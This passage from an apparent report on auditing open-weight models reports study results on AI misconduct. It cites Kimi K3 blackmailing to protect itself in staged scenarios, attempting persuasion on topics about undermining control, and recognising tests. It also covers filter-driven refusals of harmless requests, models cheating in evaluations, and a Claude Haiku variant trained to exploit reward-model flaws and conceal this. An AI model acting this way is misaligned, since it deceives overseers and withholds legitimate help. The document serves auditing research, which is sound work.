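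If a harmful request gets a useful answer through the developer's endpoint, neither the model's training nor the host's filters stopped it. SaferAI's result therefore counts against Z.ai's service as well as the model. Refusals are more ambiguous because they could come from the model or a filter, so an auditor who sees only refusals on an endpoint has learned little about the downloaded weights. An auditor who tests the weights alone can be sure that a refusal came from the model, but can't tell whether a host's filter would have caught the requests that got through.

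So SaferAI's method suits claims about the service Z.ai runs, while CAISI's suits claims about the weights Z.ai released. CAISI's is also easier for others to repeat. A company can remove or alter an endpoint before anyone reruns the test, but anyone who has kept a copy of the weights can still test them.

### Kimi K3 in two configurations

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 is the clearest sign of how much the served system can matter. Anzen Research, a small organization, published it on 10 August 2026, two weeks after Moonshot released the weights. Agarwal ran the same tests on two hosted versions of the model. One was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. The other used Moonshot's official 4-bit weights on servers run by the company Together, with reasoning off and no filter.

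| What the test measured | Moonshot: reasoning and filter on | Together: reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grader |
| Attempts to persuade a user, on topics about undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Attempts to persuade a user, on plainly harmful topics | 0% | 58% |
| Score for honesty under pressure, out of 1 | 0.94 | 0.508 |
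| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

The blackmail test puts the model in the role of a company's AI agent that could use an employee's secret to protect itself. Agarwal ran it 100 times in each configuration, and K3 resorted to blackmail in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and 22% on Together's. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand attempts, so something about the served system almost certainly made a difference. GPT-4o resorted to blackmail in 13% of runs, so K3 looks better than GPT-4o on Moonshot's service and worse on Together's. K3's honesty ranking also changed with the configuration. It scored above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.85) in one and below GPT-4o (0.54) in the other.

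The refusals of harmless requests have the most convincing explanation. On Moonshot's service, 93.1% of the benign biology questions and most of the benign requests in another test came back with an empty reply. A model that declines a request normally writes something, so Agarwal concluded that the filter was responsible. The 4% rate on Together's servers supports this. A tester who used only Moonshot's endpoint would have reported that K3 was extremely overcautious, even though the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests.

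The cause of the other gaps is unknown because Agarwal's two configurations differed in host, filter and reasoning mode. Agarwal attributes the changes in honesty and blackmail to the reasoning mode, but the experiment can't support that. A third set of runs on Together's servers, with reasoning on and still no filter, would have largely answered the question. Open weights make that possible for any auditor who can rent a suitable host or has the memory for K3's 1.56 terabytes of files. Measuring the filter's effect is harder because auditors can only access the filter through Moonshot's service.

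Recognising the test doesn't seem to be enough to explain why K3 behaves better with reasoning on. Agarwal read 100 transcripts from runs with reasoning on, and K3 identified the scenario as a test in all of them and named the experiment it came from in 42. But with reasoning off, K3 also identified the scenario as a test in 91% of the blackmail runs, and it still blackmailed somebody in about a quarter of those.

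One auditor did all of this work, and the write-up has two inconsistencies. In the main text, 22% and 26% are two graders' results for the runs on Together's servers, but an appendix labels the same range as the spread between the two configurations. The report also describes all its logs as public, then notes that K3's answers to the individual knowledge questions are missing. Moonshot had not yet replied to Agarwal's request for comment, and OpenAI had revoked the account key that Agarwal used for grading. The large gaps are probably real, given their size and how many of the tests show them, but a second auditor needs to check the exact percentages.

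Government testers also depended on a host when they examined K3 before its weights were released. UK AISI / CAISI based their overall estimate on one benchmark, ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, finished earlier that month, it had scored 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. The K3 assessment doesn't explain the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores, which is about a third as large as K3's lead. A change in the agent software or its settings could account for it.

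The two institutes also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network. This is compatible with Agarwal's finding that Moonshot's filter blocked harmless biology questions. The filter may have covered biology but not hacking, Moonshot may have changed it between the tests, or the institutes may have accessed the model by a different route. None of these possibilities would arise with a downloaded copy. When the institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, 16 days after the weights were released, they still based the overall estimate on ExploitBench.

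### Testing whether an endpoint runs the stated weights

Auditors who test the weights still need a way to know whether a given endpoint runs them. A host that charges for a large model can save money by quietly serving a smaller or more heavily quantised one. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) cites research that found commercial resellers of AI models doing this.

Comparing individual replies won't work, since a model that picks tokens at random gives different answers to the same question. The auditor has to compare distributions. The usual *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that the endpoint's replies come from the same distribution as those of the stated model:

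$$H_0: P_{\text{endpoint}} = P_{M,\,g_0},$$

where *M* is the stated model and $g_0$ is one reference configuration, such as the default settings in the model card. With an open-weight model, the auditor can produce the reference replies at home from the downloaded weights.

Model Equality Testing, a method from 2024, applies this idea to short continuations of passages from Wikipedia. It measures the distance between the two sets of replies with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

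$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here *x* and *x′* are replies from the reference copy, *y* and *y′* are replies from the endpoint, and *k* measures how similar two texts are. If both sources follow the same distribution, replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source, and the expression is zero. If the endpoint runs something else, replies from different sources are less similar, and the expression is positive.

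With a limited number of replies, the result will rarely be exactly zero even for an honest host. A common way to decide how large is too large is a permutation test. The auditor pools the replies, shuffles the labels that show where each came from, and recomputes the statistic. After *B* shuffles, of which *b* gave a value at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

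The auditor rejects the host's claim if *p* is at most a chosen level, usually 5%. That level is also the rate at which the auditor wrongly accuses honest hosts. An auditor who checks 20 honest hosts at 5% will wrongly accuse one on average, and has a 64% chance of accusing at least one.

The real false-positive rate can be far higher, because honest hosts don't all use the reference configuration. Lu and colleagues served Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in nine configurations that a host could legitimately choose, varying the sampling settings, system prompt, precision and whether reasoning was on. Each of the six existing identity tests they ran wrongly flagged the host in at least one configuration. Three of the tests, including Model Equality Testing, rejected every honest service that had reasoning switched off.

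Collecting more data makes this worse. A model's replies follow a different distribution when reasoning is off, so a test with enough samples will eventually detect the difference and wrongly flag the host. When Lu and colleagues tested their own measurements of agent behaviour against the default configuration alone, the average false-positive rate for open-weight models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the number of tasks.

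The auditor also cannot just tolerate small differences. On coding tasks, three of the permitted configurations moved Qwen3.5-27B's behaviour 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default on a standardised scale, while three altered versions of the weights moved it 1.7 to 3.1 units. With a tolerance wide enough for every honest host to pass, all three altered versions passed too.

*CertClaim* replaces the null hypothesis. The claim now comes with a list *G* of permitted configurations, and the auditor asks whether any of them could explain the endpoint's behaviour. The auditor runs the stated model in each configuration *g*, compares the endpoint with it and gets a *p*-value $p_g$. The claim fails only if every configuration fails:

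$$\text{reject if } \max_{g \in G} p_g \le 0.05.$$

This protects honest hosts because an honest host is using one of the configurations on the list. The auditor can't reject the claim without rejecting that configuration, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Catching dishonest hosts as well is harder. *CertClaim* combines several kinds of evidence for each configuration. The auditor gives the endpoint coding tasks and records its approach, how many calls it makes, and how probable its output is under the public weights. The auditor also asks separate questions that probe the weights more directly. A single configuration has to account for all the evidence. Otherwise a host might pass by serving a 4-bit copy whose coding style matched one permitted configuration and whose answers to the probes matched another.

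Lu and colleagues tested *CertClaim* on eight model claims, using 44 models and about 37,000 runs of coding tasks. Its rate of false accusations was consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 settings, compared with one setting for Model Equality Testing. They measured detection as the chance that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, for which guessing gives 0.5. *CertClaim* averaged 0.992, and none of the older methods exceeded 0.77.

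For safety, the most important substitute is a copy with its refusals removed, which may write code just as the original does. *CertClaim* perfectly separated these copies from honest services. Lu and colleagues' version of Model Equality Testing, corrected for the permitted configurations, did worse than chance on the refusal-stripped copy of Qwen3.5-27B. *CertClaim* also easily detected nearly all the quantised substitutes, with a score of 0.998. It was weakest on blends of a model with a close relative, where it scored 0.877. Blends with a quarter or less of an older version of Mistral's Devstral changed the model's behaviour less than the permitted settings did.

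Whether quantisation counts as cheating depends on the audit's list of permitted configurations. Lu and colleagues allowed Alibaba's official 8-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B but treated its official 4-bit copy as a substitute. Excluding 4-bit copies would make no sense for Kimi K3, whose official weights are in 4 bits. The guarantee against falsely accusing honest hosts holds only if the list is complete and the host keeps to one configuration during the audit. A host using a reasonable but unlisted setting could be falsely accused.

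Open weights help a great deal here because they give the auditor a reference copy that no host controls. For closed models, Lu and colleagues had to use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Comparing against that endpoint can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the developer has changed the model behind its own service.

An endpoint can pass *CertClaim*'s check and still behave less safely than the copy an auditor tested. *CertClaim* accepts the right weights with reasoning on or off, and its lists of configurations don't include filters. K3's blackmail rate differed at least fivefold between two services offering the model. For a safety result to hold for an endpoint, an auditor has to either run the safety test in every permitted configuration and report the worst score, or test the endpoint directly and repeat the test whenever the host changes something.

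## The hardware, hosted access and code needed to run an audit

Auditors who run the weights on machines they control know which system they are testing. The argument for independent checking also assumes that outsiders can do this properly. For the largest open-weight models, whether they can depends on the kind of test. One rented machine is enough to query Kimi K3, but retraining all its weights would take about twenty machines.

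### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. For a model to answer at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the chips' own memory. Moonshot published most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, and at that size they take up 1.4 TB.

The download is larger, about 1.56 TB in 96 files, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article on the release by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. About half of the difference comes from the number format, MXFP4, in which every block of 32 weights shares an extra 8-bit number that sets its scale. Each weight therefore takes 4.25 bits, which brings the total to 1.49 TB. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but this reduces computation, not memory,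 because the next token may need different parameters.

A common rented machine has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each. Their combined 1.13 TB is too little for K3, so an auditor needs two such machines. A single machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, at 288 GB each, has 2.3 TB. vLLM is a free program for running language models, and its setup guide, *Kimi K3*, gives the minimum as eight GB300s (B300s packaged with another Nvidia processor) or eight comparable AMD chips. 爱范儿 reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more, but that advice suits a company with many customers, and an auditor can wait longer for answers.

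On 28 November 2026, an H200 cost $6.88 an hour to rent and a B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Two H200 machines would therefore cost about $110 an hour and one B300 machine about $87, so K3 is cheaper to run on the newer chips. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, gives a similar H200 price of $6.53. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H200 rents rose 160% between January and October. Such increases can leave a research budget written a year ahead too small.

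Supporting a claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes 30,000 trials, or 30 million tokens at 1,000 per reply. If the B300 machine, at $87 an hour, writes 2,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous conversations, that takes a little over four hours and costs about $360. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per trial, it takes 42 hours and costs about $3,600. Time spent fixing startup problems is billed at the same rate. A government institute or a company can easily afford this, but many university groups can't, and they may also have nobody who knows how to spread a model across eight chips. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), Bau, who leads a project to share such hardware, put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

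*Kimi K3*, from the rental site Vast.ai, lists more heavily quantised copies of K3, at 1 and 2 bits per weight, that fit on one machine. At 2 bits, K3 takes up about 700 GB, which eight H200s can hold. But Moonshot didn't release those copies, and rounding this severe could change refusals and abilities a good deal. An auditor could use one of these copies to look for promising attacks, then rent the larger machine for a day to see which of them work on the official weights.

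### What gradients and fine-tuning add

To compute gradients, the auditor runs the model forwards, stores the activations, then works backwards through every layer. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so computing gradients takes about three times as much as running the model. Finding an attack string requires gradients for the input only, so the auditor needs memory for the weights and the stored activations, which may still fit on the B300 machine if the texts are short. Software is the harder problem, because programs built for serving, such as vLLM, leave out the backward pass. The auditor needs separate code that can run K3's unusual layers in both directions.

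Full fine-tuning takes far more memory because the training program has to keep several numbers for every weight. A common recipe stores the weight and its gradient at 2 bytes each, plus a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages at 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per parameter:

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 16\ \text{bytes} = 44.8\ \text{TB}.$$

This would fill 156 B300s before the program stored any activations. Twenty machines of eight would cost about $1,740 an hour.

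Most auditors would instead use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. If *W* is a matrix of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a matrix of 7,168 by 7,168 (7,168 is the width of K3's main layers) and *r* = 16, the auditor trains 229,376 numbers instead of 51.4 million, less than half a percent. Fine-tuning then needs little more memory than computing gradients does. It can't reach every change that full fine-tuning could, so a failed attempt to bring out a dangerous ability with LoRA is weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

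### How NNsight and NDIF share a model's internals

Researchers who study what happens inside models have mostly avoided large ones. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers in this field. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that cost and engineering were part of the reason, since better open-weight models existed by then.

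NNsight is a free library for writing experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs those experiments on models that it keeps loaded in memory. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that marks where to read or overwrite a value inside the model. NNsight records these operations as an *intervention graph* instead of executing them immediately, then sends the graph to NDIF. NDIF runs the researcher's operations in between the model's own and returns only the values the researcher asked to save, which can be activations, gradients or something computed from them.

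Suppose the model's computation consists of values *V* and operations *A*, and the researcher's consists of values *V′* and operations *A′*. Two sets of links join them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

The links in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, pass values from the model to the researcher's operations, and those in $\mathcal{S}$, called setters, pass results back into the model. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't take a value from layer 30 and put it into layer 10 of the same run. In one example from the paper, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the", sets three numbers in one layer to 10, and reads the next word. This makes the model invert its meaning and produce something like "lie". The experiment takes three lines of code, and adding "remote=True" to one of them sends it to NDIF.

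The graph also makes sharing safer. Anthropic's internal system for this kind of work, Garçon, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF applies each user's changes only during that user's run, which lets many people share one copy.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how much time this saves on models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their test was *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another to see which ones affect the answer. On a researcher's own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF already had the models loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF ran the patching itself faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. They also compared NDIF with Petals, which splits a model among volunteers' computers.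 The two produced ordinary output about equally fast, but NDIF was much faster at interventions because Petals has to send activations to the researcher's computer and back.

The time saved on loading matters most for short experiments. An auditor who rents a machine for a week loads the model only once, so the main benefit of NDIF for them is that it is free and somebody else maintains it.

In April 2026, NDIF's featured models included Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and researchers could request others, including checkpoints from partway through training. Its instructions for new users also mention DeepSeek-R1 models, a name shared by the original 671-billion-parameter model and much smaller models trained to imitate it. NDIF's computers are at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for education and research, but users need a US affiliation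 or a collaborator who has one.

To try to fill that gap, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025, *eDIF*) set up NDIF's software on eight GPUs at a university in Ansbach, Germany, and opened it to 16 researchers from seven countries for about six weeks. The largest of the main models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, took up five of the eight GPUs. Users sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day, and most succeeded, but models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed, and activations took a long time to download. The pilot was too small to help anyone audit a leading model. Most usefully for auditors, the group also got the core of the system working on AMD chips at another university with only minor changes to the model code, although the rest of the setup took a lot of rework.

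### Neuronpedia and hosted fine-tuning

Neuronpedia is a website that lets people study a model without programming. Visitors can look through patterns that researchers have already found in a model's activations, such as a pattern that appears when the text is about cats. They can read the texts that activate a pattern most strongly, search more than 50 million patterns, or enter new text and see which patterns it activates. The site also has tools that trace which patterns led to an answer, and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. Visitors can also *steer* a model by strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model writes, then compare the replies.

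Neuronpedia suits an auditor who wants to form a suspicion quickly. It only covers models for which somebody has already trained the tools, and coverage varies a lot. In late 2026 its list included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20B. Anyone can also run the site's software on their own hardware with their own model and download more than 4 terabytes of data, as its founder announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025).

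For fine-tuning, an auditor can use a service such as Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines. The user supplies the training data and controls the training loop in Python, while Tinker handles scheduling, GPUs and checkpoints, as InfoQ reported in *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). At launch, Tinker used LoRA. When it opened to everyone in December 2025, its largest model was the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. The company added its own open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, a release covered in Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

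Small jobs on such services are very cheap. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters. At that price, three passes through 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1.32. Larger models cost more, but the customer still pays for tokens rather than for hours on a machine that may sit idle.

| Access | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can change | Large models named by the host |
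|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary endpoint | Text, sometimes token probabilities | The prompt and some settings | Kimi K3, through Moonshot and others |
| Neuronpedia | Patterns found in advance, and how they respond to new text | The strength of chosen patterns | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| NDIF | Activations and gradients | Activations, and a temporary copy of the weights | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Tinker | Text, token probabilities, progress of training | The model's behaviour, through training | Kimi K2.6 |
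| Own copy of the weights | Everything the model computes | Everything | Whatever fits on the hardware |

NDIF comes closest to letting an auditor do what they could with a private copy of the model. It gives what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, and if the model is open-weight, the auditor can download the weights separately.

These services let the auditors with the least money examine model internals, but the hosted models lag well behind the strongest open-weight ones, which themselves lag behind the closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, about two years before Kimi K3, and has about a seventh as many parameters. At 16 bits per weight it takes up 810 GB and fits on one machine with eight H200s, the best chips that NDIF lists. K3 doesn't fit on such a machine even at 4 bits. DeepSeek-R1 is newer than Llama but dates from January 2025. Hosted fine-tuning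 is closer to the frontier. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* lists Kimi K2.6 as the replacement for two older Kimi models in June 2026. Willison quotes the company's statement that models stronger than Inkling exist, "open or closed".

### Whether a host is one more party to trust

An outside audit is meant to avoid relying on the developer, but an auditor who uses NDIF or Tinker has to rely on the host instead. The host could load the wrong version of the model, use a lower precision without saying so, or have an unnoticed bug. It can also see the auditor's experiments before publication. The developer may still have some control, because NDIF requires users to have the model provider's permission on Hugging Face. Anyone can get this permission for many models, but some developers approve users individually.

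Bau argued in 2024 that hosts should be third parties with no stake in the model's success, starting with the science foundation's own service. That makes deliberate cheating less likely but doesn't prevent bugs. A better safeguard is that other people can repeat the work elsewhere. The weights are public, NDIF's server code is free, and a researcher can save an intervention graph as a file and give it to somebody with different hardware. That person doesn't have to repeat months of exploration. If an auditor tried 50,000 prompts on a shared service and found ten that matter, somebody else can run those ten on a rented machine in an afternoon.

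Access to activations also lets an auditor check directly that the host is running the published model, which an ordinary endpoint doesn't allow. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of about 6.4 GB each at 16 bits. An auditor could download the weights of one layer, ask the host for that layer's inputs and outputs, and redo the calculation on a good desktop computer. The results should match apart from small rounding differences. A host that had substituted another model would fail this test on almost any layer, unless it could tell which requests were checks and ran the real model for those.

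The objection still partly applies to fine-tuning. Tinker withdrew Kimi K2 Thinking in June 2026, about six months after adding it, so nobody can repeat an audit of that model there. The weights are still public, but a second auditor would need to find another host or rent enough chips, then recreate the training settings. An auditor who uses a hosted service should therefore save the data, the settings and the trained adapter (the matrices *A* and *B*), which others can add to their own copy of the model. Being able to repeat an audit protects against an unreliable host only if somebody has the money and interest to do it, and there may be only a few dozen such groups for a model the size of K3.

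### The code an audit needs

To run the model from its weights, an auditor needs *inference code*, which carries out the model's calculations in the right order. Getting this code can be a serious obstacle when the design is new. K3 has two unusual components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, that existing programs didn't support. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM's developers had to do new engineering work to run K3, and their version was ready on the day Moonshot released the weights. They had described the work a week earlier, so Moonshot presumably helped them. Without such code, outsiders would have had to write their own from K3's technical report, and a mistake in it could have looked like a weakness in the model.

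Even with good code, an auditor can run a model wrongly and not notice. According to vLLM, one setting used by itself on AMD chips can "corrupt output without an error". Its commands also include an option that lets code from the model's download run on the auditor's machine, so a careful auditor reads that code first. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's repository recommends the programs SGLang and TokenSpeed as well as vLLM. Running the same hundred texts through two of these programs and comparing the token probabilities would take minutes and catch many faults.

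The prompt template matters more for K3 than for most models. Moonshot trained K3 with its earlier reasoning included in later turns, and according to the model card, published as Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, users should pass that reasoning back in full. In the card's example, K3 generates five numbers in its reasoning, gives the user three, and is then asked for the other two. It can't retrieve them if the testing software has discarded the reasoning. In a long hacking exercise, the same mistake could remove K3's plan and lead the auditor to underestimate how dangerous the model is. According to the card, K3 also always reasons before it answers, at one of three levels of effort. Agarwal's most alarming results came from a copy with reasoning off, a setting the card doesn't offer. They still show what somebody can do with the weights, but Moonshot could fairly object to treating them as K3's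 normal behaviour.

An *evaluation harness* is the program that gives a model its tasks, carries out its tool calls and records the results. In AISI's free Inspect framework, for example, a test combines a dataset of tasks, a scorer and a solver, which determines the prompts, tools and number of turns. If a developer publishes a score but not the harness, outsiders have to guess all of these choices. vLLM notes that K3 occasionally writes a tool call in a format its own parser doesn't support, and suggests checking each call and retrying. A harness that counts every such call as a failure will report a lower score than one that retries.

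Moonshot published some evidence of how much the harness matters. K3 scored 67.5 on the programming test DeepSWE with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3 with a simpler public alternative. On Moonshot's in-house programming benchmark, it scored 72.9 with Moonshot's software and 73.7 with Anthropic's. These differences are small, but the tests measure how well a model completes programming tasks, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Safety scores may not be equally stable, since CAISI's refusal results for GLM-5.2 changed completely once the model had tools and an exploit to build.

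The task set is the part that developers most often keep private. The in-house benchmark just mentioned includes cybersecurity and safety-related tasks, but outsiders can't download it. Without the tasks, an auditor can only build a similar test. If the scores differ, the auditor can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the new test is harder. An auditor also needs the exact version of the test. For SWE-Marathon, another programming test, Moonshot used a branch from 9 July 2026 with speed requirements adjusted for its own chips, so an auditor who ran the final version would be running a different test.

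Some tasks are better kept private, because developers could train on them or because the questions, such as those about weapons, can be dangerous in themselves. A developer can still make private tasks partly checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the task file, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file. A vetted auditor who later receives the tasks can then confirm that they are the ones used for the published score.

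When another model grades the answers, auditors also need its name, version and exact instructions. Gautam and colleagues found that the choice of judge accounted for a quarter of the variation in their safety scores. Moonshot names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for one of its tests of tool use, but that model is closed. Once Google withdraws it, nobody will be able to repeat the grading exactly, as they could with an open-weight judge.

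Logs are the cheapest of these materials to use, because reading them doesn't require a machine that can run K3. An Inspect log contains the settings, every message and tool call, and the score. A researcher can apply a new scorer to old logs without running the model again. Logs also show how a model succeeded. Irregular's transcripts revealed that GLM-5.3 had often reconstructed code from memory, and UK AISI published a post in July 2026 about models cheating in its evaluations. If a developer releases only the final scores, outsiders can't find such cases.

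Someone could edit a log before publishing it, but open weights make this easier to detect. For each token $x_t$ in a logged reply, the auditor computes how improbable the model found it and subtracts the average improbability the model would expect at that point:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H_t\right], \quad H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

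If the model wrote the text, sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, *D* should be close to zero over a long transcript. Text from a person or a different model will usually raise it above zero. Moonshot used those settings for K3's agent tests, so the check would work on their logs if Moonshot published them in full, including the reasoning. The check can't detect runs that the developer left out.

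## What auditors learn from a model's internals

An auditor who has the weights, enough hardware and working code can read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs. People who argue for independent checking assume that this can settle a safety claim without the developer's files. Several times since 2025, researchers have tested part of that assumption by hiding a fault in a model and comparing how often auditors found it with and without access to the internals. Access to the internals helped in some of these experiments, but well-chosen prompts and the training data usually helped more.

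### A hidden objective in Claude Haiku 3.5

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a fault into a model and other groups look for it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited flaws in *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. The researchers first trained Haiku on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal this.

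*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. But earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access", according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An auditor who can search the data may simply come across the Oxford study. People who download an open-weight model rarely get its training data, so the game doesn't show how they would do with the weights alone.

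### How a sparse autoencoder works

One tool from the game is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An activation in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is a list of 8,192 numbers, and single numbers rarely mean anything. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many of them. An SAE is meant to separate these concepts.

The researcher runs the model on a large body of text and stores the activation *h* at one layer for every token. An encoder turns *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths $f_i$, and a decoder rebuilds *h* by adding up one fixed direction $d_i$ per feature:

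$$f = \text{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises heavy use of features, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from only a few. The SAE in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* takes activations from layer 50 of the 70B model and uses 121 features for a typical token.

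Training doesn't give the features names, so a person or, more often, another language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label such as "cats". Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the usual check on a label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active, and that a label can pass even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature represents.

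A more convincing way to check a feature's label is to change the feature and watch the model's answer. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the label had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed that way. But each prompt takes a lot of human work, and nobody can do this for every feature of a large model.

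### Separating the weights from the training data

The SAE that the human teams used had been trained on the documents about the Oxford study. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues later replaced the teams with an AI agent. The agent could find the hidden objective with an SAE trained on the model's own data but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, failed with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

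Haiku's weights are private, but anyone can study a copy of the experiment. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and published the weights and data. Two techniques that had worked on Haiku failed on the Llama copy once it had learned to conceal its objective. Marks and colleagues had made Haiku write the user's side of a conversation, which revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples, or describe the assistant in the third person, which did so in 11.4%.

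The group then applied Goodfire's SAE, which had not been trained on the Oxford documents. One of the 20 most active features activated when the model exploited a supposed flaw, for instance by recommending films or adding unnecessary decimal places. It also activated on the documents.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers already knew the answer, and they ranked the features using prompts from the model's training data, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. In the original Llama, the same feature mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text, so its label would not have led anyone to reward models. The researchers didn't run a new auditing game, and they said they didn't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

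### How a natural language autoencoder works

The strongest result for white-box access without training data comes from a newer tool, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An NLA turns an activation into a few short pieces of English, then tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study.

1. **Write.** The *verbaliser*, a full copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt with the activation *h* in place of one token and writes an explanation *z*.
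2. **Rebuild.** The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer that *h* came from, reads *z* and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$.
3. **Score.** The training program computes the squared distance between *h* and $\hat{h}$. The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several explanations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

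Two exact copies of a model can't do this at the start, because the verbaliser has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries, because the score doesn't require readable English.

The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

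$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The summaries alone bring an NLA to 0.3 or 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation did not survive the trip through English.

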